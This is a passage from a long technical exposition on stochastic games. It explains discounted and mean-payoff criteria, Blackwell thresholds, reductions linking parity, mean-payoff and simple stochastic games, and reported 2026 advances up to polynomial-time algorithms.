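Without discounting, the value equation can have infinitely many solutions. For example, Max wants to reach a target and owns a state with two actions. "Wait" changes nothing, and "Try" reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses for good. The equation is v = max(v, ½), which every number from 1/2 upwards solves, although Max's true chance is 1/2. Knowing the true value is also not enough to choose an optimal strategy, because both actions attain the maximum at v = ½, but Max never reaches the target by always waiting. In the discounted proof, any maximising action is optimal because the term γⁿv\*(sₙ) vanishes as n grows. Here, if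 Max always waits, the corresponding term stays at 1/2 while Max collects nothing.

### Mean payoff and reaching a target

In the restarting game, n steps of best play earn Max exactly n. The total has no limit, but the average per step is always 1. A mean-payoff game scores play by this long-run average, usually the expected value of

lim inf (as n → ∞) of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

The definition uses a lower limit because a player could alternate between ever longer runs of high and low rewards, so that the average never converges. If both policies are stationary, the average converges.

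If Max always stops in the restarting game, the average reward is 1 per step. If Max always goes, the rewards alternate between 0 and 3 when Min pays, for an average of 1.5, and between 0 and 1 when Min returns, for an average of 0.5. The saddle point is therefore (stop, return), with value 1. Stopping is now best for Max because it no longer ends the game.

Two tables replace the single fixed point. One holds the mean payoff g(s) from each state, and the other holds a relative value h(s), which measures the advantage of starting in s over starting elsewhere. In Max's states they satisfy

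g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ], over the actions a that attain the first maximum.

In Min's states, the equations use minima instead. The first equation selects actions by where they lead in the long run, and the second selects among those that tie. The restarting game has g = 1 and h = 0 in both states. Akian and colleagues credit Elon Kohlberg (1980) with the theorem that such tables always exist.

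A simple stochastic game has no rewards along the way. Max tries to reach a target state, Min tries to prevent it, and the value of a state is the probability that Max succeeds. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, describe Condon's version, in which each chance state leads to one of two next states with equal probability. Every such game is also a mean-payoff game in which the target gives a reward of 1 per step forever and every other state gives 0. The long-run average reward is then 1 if play reaches the target and 0 if it does not.

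In both kinds of game, the payoff can jump when a policy changes slightly. In the waiting example, Max reaches the target with probability 1/2 if it tries with any positive probability at each step, but with probability 0 if it never tries.

### From discounted games to the mean payoff

Gillette's 1957 paper dropped the rule in Shapley's model that every step has some chance of ending the game. In 1969, Liggett and Lippman corrected the paper's proof for turn-based games.

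Their proof approaches the undiscounted game through discounted ones, using an idea that Blackwell had introduced for MDPs in 1962. Take any pair of deterministic stationary policies. Its discounted payoff from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, because it solves linear equations whose coefficients contain γ. From A in the running example, the payoffs are

- 1 if Max stops,
- 3γ if Max goes and Min pays,
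- 2γ/(2 − γ²) if Max goes and Min returns.

Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, there is a last crossing point below 1, and the ranking of the payoffs never changes above it. A pair that is a saddle point for one discount factor between that point and 1 is therefore a saddle point for every discount factor in that range, which makes it Blackwell optimal.

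In the running example, stopping and (go, return) are equally good at γ = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732. Max should stop below that value and go above it, while Min should return in either case. The pair (go, return), which was optimal at 0.8, is therefore Blackwell optimal.

As γ tends to 1, 1 − γ times the discounted payoff of a fixed pair of stationary policies tends to their mean payoff. In the restarting game, for example, (go, return) has discounted payoff γ/(1 − γ²) from A, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives γ/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2. Multiplying the saddle-point inequalities by 1 − γ and taking the limit shows that the maximizer cannot raise the mean payoff, and the minimizer cannot lower it, by switching to another deterministic stationary policy. Policies with memory do not help either, because a player facing a fixed stationary opponent faces an MDP, and every mean-payoff MDP has an optimal policy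 that is deterministic and stationary.

The argument works only if one policy stays optimal as γ rises. The Big Match has no such policy, because Max's optimal probability of picking Top changes whenever γ does.

Blackwell optimality is stricter than mean-payoff optimality. In the original running example, all four pairs of policies have a mean payoff of 0, because play ends and the rewards stop. All four are therefore mean-payoff optimal, but only (go, return) is Blackwell optimal. For MDPs, Arthur Veinott introduced a scale of criteria between these two. For γ near 1, a pair's discounted payoff is a series that starts with g/(1 − γ), followed by a constant and then rising powers of 1 − γ. Mean-payoff optimality compares only g. The next level also compares the constants, which in the running example are the undiscounted totals of 1, 3 and 2 from A, and this is enough to single out (go,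 return). *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) extended the scale to two players.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

The Blackwell threshold is the discount factor above which every optimal pair is also Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.732 in the running example. Anyone who knows an upper bound on it can solve a mean-payoff game by solving the discounted game with a γ above that bound.

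*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-player example to show that the required γ can be extremely close to 1. In its simplest form, the example has n states, and Max has a choice only in the first. "Rest" gives a reward of 0 and keeps Max there. "Gamble" gives a reward of 1, and a fair coin toss moves Max to the second state on heads and leaves Max in the first on tails. In each later state except the last, the reward is 0 and another toss moves Max to the next state on heads and back to the first on tails. Once in the last state, Max stays there and receives a reward of −1 at every step.

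A Max who always gambles will eventually toss n − 1 heads in a row and lose 1 per step from then on, so resting is better in the long run. But a single gamble earns 1 now and has only a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of causing a loss of roughly 1/(1 − γ), so gambling stays optimal until 1/(1 − γ) is about 2ⁿ⁻¹. With 11 states, Max still gambles at γ = 0.999. With 31 states, γ must be within about a billionth of 1 before resting is optimal, and with 61 states, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the required γ to 1.

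This example has a coin toss in almost every state. *On discounted approximations of undiscounted stochastic games and Markov decision processes* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2013) had shown that γ may have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player, a single random state, and rewards and probabilities of modest size.

We can bound the threshold from above using the polynomials whose roots give the crossing points. Let γ = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is an interest rate that tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. In the running example, stopping and going are equally good when 1 − 2ρ − 2ρ² = 0. By a bound of Cauchy's, any positive root of a polynomial with integer coefficients is at least 1/(2H), where H is the largest absolute value of a coefficient. Here H = 2, so the crossing must be at ρ = 1/4 or above, and it is in fact at about 0.366.

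For a general game, the task is to bound the coefficients without listing all the policies. Suppose the game has n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that any ρ below

1 / ( 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C )

is small enough, where C is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. Earlier work compared all pairs of policies. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which keeps the coefficients smaller. The hard example shows that the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ cannot be avoided. The table applies three bounds to the running example, where n = 3 (counting the end state), W = 3 and M = 2:

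| Source | Value of 1/(1 − γ) guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|
| Gurvich and Miltersen | 7.1 × 10¹² |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 92,160 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 289 |
| Exact threshold | 3.73 |

Gaubert and colleagues also derived bounds by a second method. It relied on a theorem in number theory that was missing a necessary condition, so the 2026 paper repaired the method. The figure in the table does not depend on this method.

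Games without chance are easier if only the mean payoff matters. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that 1/(1 − γ) then needs to be only of order Wn³. Even without chance, Blackwell optimality can require 1/(1 − γ) to grow faster than any polynomial in n, as Allamigeon and colleagues show with one-player examples.

Akian and colleagues avoid large discount factors by running strategy iteration directly on the mean payoffs and relative values. A round may change the policy without improving any mean payoff, and a naive version of this method can then cycle. Their algorithm prevents this by computing the new relative values from the old ones in such rounds.

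### From one player to two under other scoring rules

Gimbert and Zielonka proved that if one-player games under a given scoring rule have optimal deterministic stationary policies, then so do two-player games under the same rule. Mean-payoff MDPs have such policies, so this theorem gives a second proof of the mean-payoff result.

The condition on one-player games must hold both when Max is the only player and when Min is. It must also hold for the games that the proof constructs by deleting actions or copying the game. The theorem therefore applies to any class of games that contains the results of both operations, such as all chance-free games or all games whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself.

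Checking one-player games without chance is not enough for games with chance. In Horn's example, Max needs at least one 1 and no 2. Without chance, deterministic stationary policies are enough because Max can safely repeat a route that has produced a 1 and no 2. With chance, every repetition risks a 2, so these policies may no longer be enough.

Gimbert found a test for the one-player condition. Max has an optimal deterministic stationary policy in every one-player game if the score does not depend on any finite opening stretch of play, and if shuffling two plays together never scores higher than the better of the two. The long-run average meets both conditions, at least when it uses the upper limit, because a shuffle of two sequences cannot have a higher average than both. The one-player condition for Min needs a separate argument.

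The overtaking criterion, a stricter way of comparing undiscounted plays, fails the condition. It prefers play A to play B if A's running total is at least as high as B's from some step onwards. Suppose a single player can repeat either the rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 or the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The second total is ahead after one step, the first is ahead after three, and they are level after four. This pattern repeats, so the criterion prefers neither play. Both have a mean payoff of 1/2. Blackwell optimality favours the second, because 1 + γ³ exceeds γ + γ² for every discount factor γ below 1.

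### Turning rewards into chances of winning

A discounted game can also become a simple stochastic game. The construction uses the reading of γ as the probability that play continues:

1. Shift and scale the rewards so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
2. After each action, stop with probability 1 − γ.
3. If play stops after an action with scaled reward r, send it to the target with probability r and to a losing state with probability 1 − r.
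4. If play does not stop, draw the next state as before.

Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s under a fixed pair of stationary policies. Then x(s) = (1 − γ) · r + γ Σ p(s′) x(s′), where r is the scaled reward in s and p(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. The discounted payoffs times 1 − γ satisfy the same equations, so the two games rank all pairs of policies in the same way. Gurvich and Miltersen use this construction, though their text mistakenly swaps the probabilities of stopping and continuing.

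In the running example, dividing the rewards by 3 is enough. The original end state pays nothing more, so it can serve as the losing state:

| Action | Target | Losing state | Other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1/15 | 14/15 | none |
| go | 0 | 3/15 | B: 12/15 |
| pay | 3/15 | 12/15 | none |
| return | 1/15 | 8/15 | A: 6/15 |

At A, Max can reach the target with probability 1/15 ≈ 0.067 by stopping or 4/51 ≈ 0.078 by going. At B, Min can limit this probability to 5/51 ≈ 0.098 by returning, compared with 0.2 by paying. Multiplying 4/51 and 5/51 by 15 undoes the division by 3 and the multiplication by 0.2, giving back 20/17 and 25/17.

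Fair coins can produce these probabilities. For "return", four tosses give 16 equally likely outcomes. One leads to the target, eight to the losing state and six to A, and the last leads to another four tosses. Zwick and Paterson showed that coin tosses can replace arbitrary rational probabilities with only a polynomial increase in the size of the game.

### The chain from parity games to simple stochastic games

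A parity game gives each state a whole number called its priority. Max wins if the smallest priority that play visits infinitely often is even. In program verification, the priorities can encode requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The table shows how to translate one kind of game into another:

| From | To | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mean-payoff | give large positive rewards to even priorities and large negative ones to odd priorities |
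| Mean-payoff | Discounted | choose γ above the Blackwell threshold |
| Discounted | Simple stochastic | stop with probability 1 − γ and turn rewards into chances |
| Simple stochastic | Mean-payoff | let the target pay 1 forever |

A chance-free game with ten states illustrates the first step. Its priorities 0, 1 and 2 are replaced by rewards of 100, −10 and 1. Under stationary deterministic policies, play eventually repeats a cycle of at most ten states. If the cycle contains a 0, its total is at least 100 − 90 = 10. If its smallest priority is 1, its total is at most −10 + 9 = −1. The sign of the mean payoff therefore shows who wins. Gurvich and Miltersen credit the reduction for games with chance to Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger.

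For the second step, γ may need to be exponentially close to 1, but it can be written with polynomially many digits. Each translation in the table therefore takes polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for simple stochastic games would solve all four kinds of game efficiently. With chance, the last three rows form a loop, so mean-payoff, discounted and simple stochastic games are equally hard up to polynomial factors. Parity games with chance are also equally hard, because a simple stochastic game becomes a parity game if the target has priority 0 and all other states have priority 1. The loop fails for games without chance, because turning a discounted game into a simple stochastic game introduces random moves.

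The last row produces games with rewards of 0 and 1 and probabilities of 1/2. Gurvich and Miltersen showed that solving these is as hard as solving mean-payoff games with chance whose rewards and probabilities are arbitrarily long rational numbers, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers.

Discounted and parity games are also special cases of a single class, which Gimbert and Zielonka define in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*. The payoff of a game in this class combines a discounted sum with a score for what happens in the limit. In an equivalent form, play may stop by chance after finitely many steps or go on forever.

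Until recently, reducing parity games with chance to simple stochastic games meant passing through mean-payoff and discounted games. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) does it in one step, which Chatterjee and Nathanaël Fijalkow had conjectured to be possible. Every move to a state with an even priority gets a small chance of going to a winning state instead, and every move to a state with an odd priority gets a small chance of going to a losing one. Lower priorities get larger chances. Once play settles into a group of states it never leaves, the lowest priority in the group is by far the most likely to end play, so the player that priority favors almost always wins. The chances must also be small enough that play rarely ends before it settles, and most of the proof consists of the probability bounds for these two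 requirements.

Every optimal policy in the new game is also optimal in the parity game, but an optimal policy in the parity game may not be optimal in the new one. The winning probabilities differ slightly between the two games, so the last step is to evaluate the policy in the parity game. Berthon and colleagues do not expect the method to be fast in practice because it requires such small probabilities.

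## How hard is it to compute the optimal policies?

A computer can find optimal policies by trying all the deterministic stationary ones, but a game with 1,000 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In practice, a problem can be called easy if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a polynomial in L, the number of bits needed to write down the states, actions, rewards, probabilities and γ. Strategy iteration runs in polynomial time only if γ is fixed. If γ is not fixed, no polynomial-time algorithm for games with chance was known until November 2026.

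### A policy as a certificate

Complexity theorists usually start from a yes-or-no question, such as "is the value of state s at least t?" Such a question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Anne Condon showed in 1992 that the question about a state's value is in both classes for simple stochastic games.

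The certificate for "yes" is a deterministic stationary policy for Max, which is at most 1,000 bits long in a game with 1,000 states and two actions in each. The computer checks it by fixing the policy, solving the MDP that Min then faces, and comparing the result with t. The certificate for "no" is a policy for Min, which the computer checks by solving Max's MDP.

In the running example, Max's policy "go" is enough to prove that the value of A is at least 1.1, because Max then gets 2.4 if Min pays and 20/17 ≈ 1.176 if Min returns. Min's policy "return" is enough to prove that the value is less than 1.2, because Max then gets 1 by stopping or about 1.176 by going.

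The check takes polynomial time because linear programming solves MDPs. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older linear programming algorithms were not strongly polynomial. OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time, and therefore also MDPs for every γ.

In a discounted game, the table of values can serve as the certificate instead. Its entries are fractions of polynomial length, and a computer can check it by applying the Bellman operator once and seeing whether the table stays the same. The operator has only one fixed point, so only one table passes. Marcin Jurdziński used this uniqueness in 1998 to place mean-payoff and parity games in UP ∩ coUP, the corresponding classes in which each answer has exactly one certificate.

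If any problem in both NP and coNP were NP-complete, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Membership in both was therefore good evidence that solving these games was not among the hardest problems in NP, but it gave no fast way to find a certificate. Linear programming and primality testing were also known to be in both classes before researchers found polynomial-time algorithms for them, in 1979 and 2002.

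### One problem in several forms

The translations in the previous section make the different kinds of game with chance equally hard, as long as γ is part of the input. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved this in 2009 using polynomial-time Turing reductions, so a program for any one of these problems can be used as a subroutine to solve the others with polynomial extra work.

"Solving" a game can mean finding its values or finding optimal policies. The difference is small for a discounted game, but without discounting the values do not always show which action to choose, as in the previous section's example of waiting or trying. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that in mean-payoff games, even without chance, finding optimal policies when all the values are known is as hard as solving the game without them.

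### Faster than trying every policy

In 1995 Walter Ludwig gave a randomised algorithm for simple stochastic games whose expected running time is subexponential, growing roughly like a constant raised to the power √n for n states. It adapts an idea that Gil Kalai had used for linear programming. Suppose each of Max's n states has two actions, and Max has some current policy. The algorithm then does the following:

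1. Pick one of Max's states at random and freeze its current action.
2. Solve the smaller game, in which Max has n − 1 free states, by the same method.
3. If the frozen state's other action is no improvement, stop. Otherwise switch to it and solve the game again from the new policy.

The second solution in step 3 is cheaper than it looks. Rank Max's states by how well Max could do with each one stuck on its current action. After a switch at the state ranked i-th from the bottom, Max's policy already does better than any policy that keeps the old action at that state or at a lower-ranked one. Values never fall from then on, so these i states never return to their old actions. Only n − i choices remain open, and i is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n. If T(n) bounds the expected number of policies the algorithm evaluates, then T(0) = 1 and

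T(n) = T(n − 1) + (T(0) + T(1) + … + T(n − 1))/n.

This grows like e to the power 2√n. For n = 100, it gives about 28 million, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ policies.

For states with more than two actions, a related algorithm deletes a random action that the current policy does not use, solves the remaining game and then tests whether the deleted action would help. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (July 2026) tightened the bound on this algorithm's running time, making it the fastest randomised algorithm known at the time, slightly faster than a 2015 algorithm by Thomas Dueholm Hansen and Uri Zwick.

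### Games with few random states

Chance is the main source of difficulty in simple stochastic games. Without random states, retrograde analysis finds which player can force a win. In 2009, Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn used this in an algorithm for games with k random states. The algorithm tries a ranking of the random states from best to worst for Max. Max then steers play towards the best random state it can reach whatever Min does, and Min does the opposite. This fixes both policies, and linear equations give the probability of reaching the target from each state. If these probabilities agree with the ranking and pass the tests for optimality, the game is solved. Otherwise the algorithm tries another ranking.

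The k random states can be ranked in k! ways, or 3,628,800 for k = 10. For random states that toss a fair coin, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen later replaced the factor k! in the running time with k · 2ᵏ, which is 10,240 for k = 10. The running time grows only linearly with the total number of states.

With rewards along the way, ranking the random states is not enough, because a player may accept a worse random state for better rewards on the way to it. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2015), in *A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*, solved such games in pseudo-polynomial time when the number of random states is fixed. This means the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the rewards, not in their number of digits, so a reward of a billion, which takes 30 bits to write, can take a billion steps. They also pointed out that a pseudo-polynomial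 algorithm for any number of random states would give a polynomial one, because games with rewards of 0 and 1 and fair coins are as hard as those with long numbers.

### Semidefinite programming

Linear programmes cannot directly express the condition that a state's value is the larger of two numbers at some states and the smaller at others. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, showed that semidefinite programmes can. These are linear programmes that can also require a matrix of unknowns to be positive semidefinite. For a symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries Y and Z and off-diagonal entry X, this means that Y and Z are non-negative and X² ≤ YZ.

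The reduction works with inequalities such as x ≤ max(y, z) at one of Max's states and x ≤ (y + z)/2 at a random state. It replaces the unknowns with X = tˣ, Y = tʸ and Z = tᶻ, where t is a very large number. The inequality for the average becomes exactly X² ≤ YZ. The inequality for the maximum becomes X ≤ Y + Z, which is accurate up to a factor of 2 and so changes the exponents little when t is large. A minimum needs only the two inequalities X ≤ Y and X ≤ Z.

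This showed that all the games in this section are no harder than a well-studied problem, but it did not give a polynomial-time algorithm. Solvers for semidefinite programmes find approximate solutions, but deciding exactly whether a solution exists is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

### Finding a fixed point with unreliable directions

The advances of 2026 came largely from treating a game as a fixed-point problem, in which an algorithm can evaluate the Bellman operator T at any table of n values and must find the fixed point v\*. Value iteration always evaluates T at the latest table, which is slow when γ is close to 1. Starting with a range for each entry and narrowing it by bisection, as one does to find the zero of an increasing function, could be much faster.

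The difficulty is that T is guaranteed to move only some entries towards their true values. Let d be the largest error of any entry in a table u. T brings every entry to within γd of its true value, so an entry with error d must get closer, but other entries can move further away. In the running example, applying T to u(A) = 1.1 and u(B) = 0 gives 1 at A and 1.44 at B. B has the larger error and moves towards its true value of 1.471, but A falls to 1 when it should rise to 1.176. Without v\*, an algorithm cannot determine which entry has the larger error.

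Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis had earlier found a way to choose the tables that needs only a polynomial number of evaluations, but working out which table to try next took exponential time. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with combining that method and the decomposition theorem into the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games. The decomposition splits the n entries into groups and solves one group inside another. Smaller groups reduce the time needed to choose each table, but nesting multiplies the number of evaluations. Groups of about √n entries balance these two effects.

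### Quasipolynomial time, October 2026

Soleymani and Farina reduced the computation further by shrinking a box around the fixed point v\*. The box starts as a cube known to contain v\*, rescaled to have sides of length 1. In each round, for each entry of v\*, the algorithm moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the side length. At least one of these faces is at least half a side length from v\* in that direction, so one can always be moved without excluding v\*. Each round multiplies the side length by 7/8, so after 156 rounds it is below one billionth.

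To choose the faces, the algorithm divides the entries into two halves and solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each half while holding the other half at the centre of the box. The combined solutions give correct answers only for faces that are extremely close to v\*. The algorithm therefore collects answers from many slightly different boxes and takes a majority vote, using boosting, a machine-learning technique. Finding a fixed point with d entries to accuracy ε takes log(1/ε) to the power O(log² d) steps.

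At about the same time, OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms that use the structure of the games, in particular that T is monotone. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them among several hundred results that an unreleased internal model produced. A paper dated 25 September covers mean-payoff games without chance. *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time*, dated 5 October, gives an algorithm for games with chance that takes 2 to the power O((log L)²) bit operations.

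The October algorithm finds the states whose mean payoff is at least 0. Subtracting t from every reward lowers every mean payoff by t, so the algorithm can also test whether each value is at least t. In the restarting version of the running example, the test succeeds for t = 1 and fails for t = 1.01. The values are fractions with denominators of limited length, so a binary search over t finds them exactly in polynomially many runs.

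The table compares the growth of four functions, with constants left out and logarithms to base 2:

| L | L³ | 2 to the power (log L)² | 2 to the power √L | 2ᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about a thousand (2¹⁰) | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2³² | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| about a million (2²⁰) | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2 to the power 1,048,576 |
| about a billion (2³⁰) | 2⁹⁰ | 2⁹⁰⁰ | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2 to the power 1,073,741,824 |

The quasipolynomial function in the third column falls below the subexponential one in the fourth only when L exceeds 65,536.

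### Polynomial time, November 2026

In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information.

A lemma in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, by Tianhang Lu, Han Xiao and Qizhi Fang, leads to the same conclusion. It applies to any function that maps an n-dimensional cube to itself and never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points. For such a function, an algorithm can find a point that the function moves by at most 2⁻ᑫ, in time polynomial in n and q. Soleymani and Farina had already pointed out in October that a polynomial algorithm for this problem would make simple stochastic games solvable in polynomial time, and therefore also mean-payoff and parity games with chance.

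Suppose a discounted game has rewards of at most 1,000 and γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, and we want every value to within 2⁻ᵃ. The values can be as large as 1,000/(1 − γ), so scaling them to fit the cube uses up about 60 bits of accuracy. A table's error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the amount by which T changes it, which uses up another 50 bits, so q = a + 110 is enough. The a needed to identify the optimal actions grows only in proportion to n times the number of digits in the probabilities and γ. The total time is therefore polynomial in L, and it depends on 1/(1 − γ) only through its number of digits.

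The lemma rests on a search method that Lu and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's paper on linear programming. The method proposes points and records, for each coordinate, whether the function pushes it up or down. To cope with the unreliable directions described above, it simulates a market among a very large pool of "experts", each of which bets on a guess about a few coordinates of the fixed point. Bets that agree with the observed directions gain wealth. The method then proposes the point that minimises the total payoff the experts expect, weighted by their wealth, which keeps the total wealth from growing. Experts with correct guesses would grow too rich if the search kept failing, so it must succeed within a limited number of proposals. The computer never lists the experts individually, because those with similar guesses always have the same wealth and it can handle them as a group.

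The number of proposals is at most on the order of n⁶⁰ times a logarithm. For a game with 1,000 states this is about 10¹⁸⁰, so the result resolves the theoretical question but does not give a usable program. People who need to solve large games still use strategy iteration, despite its exponential worst case.

These algorithms rely on the Bellman operator being a contraction. The operator is also monotone, and simple stochastic games reduce to finding a fixed point of a monotone function on a grid. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this more general problem under standard cryptographic assumptions. Under the same assumptions, a method that used only monotonicity would therefore not run in polynomial time.

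### Halving the gap between two guarantees

The main theorem of Lu and colleagues gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for any fixed number of random states. They first solve discounted games without chance, for every γ. Their algorithm keeps a policy for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Compute L(s), the amount that Max's policy guarantees from each state, and U(s), the amount that Min's policy holds Max to. The true value lies between them. Let W be the largest gap U(s) − L(s), and stop if W = 0.
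2. Let y(s) be the midpoint of L(s) and U(s), and let H = W/4.
3. For each action, compute its offset, which is r + γ · y(next state) − y(s).
4. Find a correction u(s) between −H and H for every state, such that u(s) is the best available value of offset + u(next state) for the state's owner, cut off at −H or H if it falls outside that range.
5. Max switches to the action that is best in step 4 wherever y(s) + u(s) − H is above L(s). Min does the same wherever y(s) + u(s) + H is below U(s).

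The three-state game from the section on algorithms shows how this works. Min moves from X to Y or Z. Max can leave from Y for 2 or from Z for 3, or go back to X for 1.8 from Y or for nothing from Z. With γ = 0.8, letting both players switch at once made their policies cycle forever, starting from "leave" at both Y and Z and "to Z" at X. From the same start, the new algorithm computes W = 1.72, H = 0.43 and the following table:

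| State | L | U | Midpoint y | Correction u | y + u − H | y + u + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.97 | 2.83 |
| Y | 2 | 3.72 | 2.86 | 0.43 | 2.86 | 3.72 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.57 | 3.43 |

Only Y meets the condition for a switch, since 2.86 is above 2, so Max changes to "back" there. Both guarantees are then 2.4, 3.72 and 3 at X, Y and Z, and the algorithm stops. Unlike in the cycle, Min doesn't move to Y, because the correction at Y already accounts for Max's better action.

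In general, W falls by at least half in each round. Let q(s) be the larger of L(s) and y(s) + u(s) − H. Where q(s) equals L(s), Max's old action still secures it. At Max's other states, the new action's reward plus γ · q(next state) exceeds q(s) by at least (1 − γ)(H − u(next state)), which is nonnegative because no correction is above H. At Min's states the same holds for every action. One more step of play under the new policy therefore never takes Max below q, so by the monotonicity argument used for strategy iteration, Max's new guarantee is at least q. By symmetry, Min's new guarantee is at most y + u + H. Since q is at least y + u − H, the new gap is at most 2H, which is W/2.

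γ doesn't appear in step 4, so the amount of computation in a round does not depend on how close γ is to 1.

Halving alone would only bring W close to zero, but W is always a difference between the payoffs of two pairs of policies, and such differences can have only certain sizes. Suppose every possible gap had the form a · 1,000,000 + b, with a and b whole numbers between −10 and 10. A nonzero gap is then either at most 10 or at least 999,990. Starting from the largest possible gap, four rounds bring it below 999,990, so it is at most 10. Four more rounds bring it below 1, so it is 0. Eight rounds would still be enough with 10¹⁰⁰ in place of 1,000,000. Lu and colleagues prove that in every game without chance, the possible gaps fall into polynomially many clusters like these, whatever the rewards are.

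### Removing random states one at a time

To handle chance, Lu and colleagues replace a random state with an end state with unknown payoff x, which leaves a game with one fewer random state. The correct x is the one that equals the average value, in this new game, of the states the random state could lead to.

In the running example, let C be the moment just before the coin toss that follows "return". If C is worth x, the rest of the game has no chance in it, and

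v(B) = min( 3, 1 + 0.8x ), v(A) = max( 1, 0.8 · v(B) ).

The correct x satisfies x = ½ · v(A). Raising x raises ½ · v(A) by less, so the difference ½ · v(A) − x falls as x rises and is zero at exactly one point. The correct x is therefore above a trial value if the difference there is positive, and below it if the difference is negative.

The algorithm now runs the solver for games without chance and carries x along as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities that contain x, the algorithm works out where they would be equal and tests that point. In the running example, this happens twice:

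- "Pay" gives 3 at B and "return" gives 1 + 0.8x, which are equal at x = 2.5. Solving the game with x = 2.5 gives v(A) = 2.4, and ½ · 2.4 is less than 2.5. The correct x is therefore below 2.5, so Min should return.
- "Stop" gives 1 at A and "go" gives 0.8 + 0.64x, which are equal at x = 0.3125. Solving the game with this x gives v(A) = 1, and ½ · 1 is more than 0.3125. The correct x is therefore higher, so Max should go.

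The run ends with the optimal pair (go, return), although it never computed the correct x, which is 10/17.

With several random states, the trial games also contain random states, and the algorithm solves them in the same way. If the solver for k − 1 random states takes T operations, the solver for k simulates up to T comparisons, each of which may require a trial run of T operations. Each additional random state therefore roughly squares the running time. If a game without random states took N³ operations, a game with one would take about N⁶, with two N¹², and with ten N³⁰⁷². The bound is N to the power O(2ᵏ), where N is the number of states plus the number of actions plus 2.

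For mean-payoff games, the algorithm picks a γ close enough to 1 to preserve the optimal policies, solves the discounted game, and computes the mean payoffs of the resulting pair of policies by solving linear equations. For fixed k, the procedure is strongly polynomial and works with arbitrary real rewards and probabilities.

### What follows for mean-payoff and parity games

Vladimir Gurvich, Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether mean-payoff games without chance have a polynomial-time algorithm. They do, because these games are the case k = 0 of the theorem of Lu and colleagues, which gives policies as well as values. Parity games are a special case of mean-payoff games, so they also have a polynomial-time algorithm.

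| Game, with no limit on γ | Known before September 2026 | Known by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, no chance | quasipolynomial | polynomial |
| Mean-payoff or discounted, no chance | subexponential, or pseudo-polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| Mean-payoff, fixed number of random states | pseudo-polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| Any of these with unlimited chance | subexponential | polynomial |

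The quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games, found in 2017, made them look easier than mean-payoff games for nine years. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) notes that nobody had found a polynomial reduction from mean-payoff games to parity games. The lack of such a reduction no longer matters for whether these games can be solved in polynomial time.

The same paper describes an older plan for solving mean-payoff games, for which a strongly polynomial linear programming algorithm would have been enough if it belonged to a broad class that includes many pivoting methods. Pivoting methods move from corner to corner of the feasible region. On 24 November OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm of a different type, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path along the edges always connects any two corners.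 As Huiberts explains, the disproof means that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time. Lu and colleagues still solved the games by reusing the search method inside the new algorithm.

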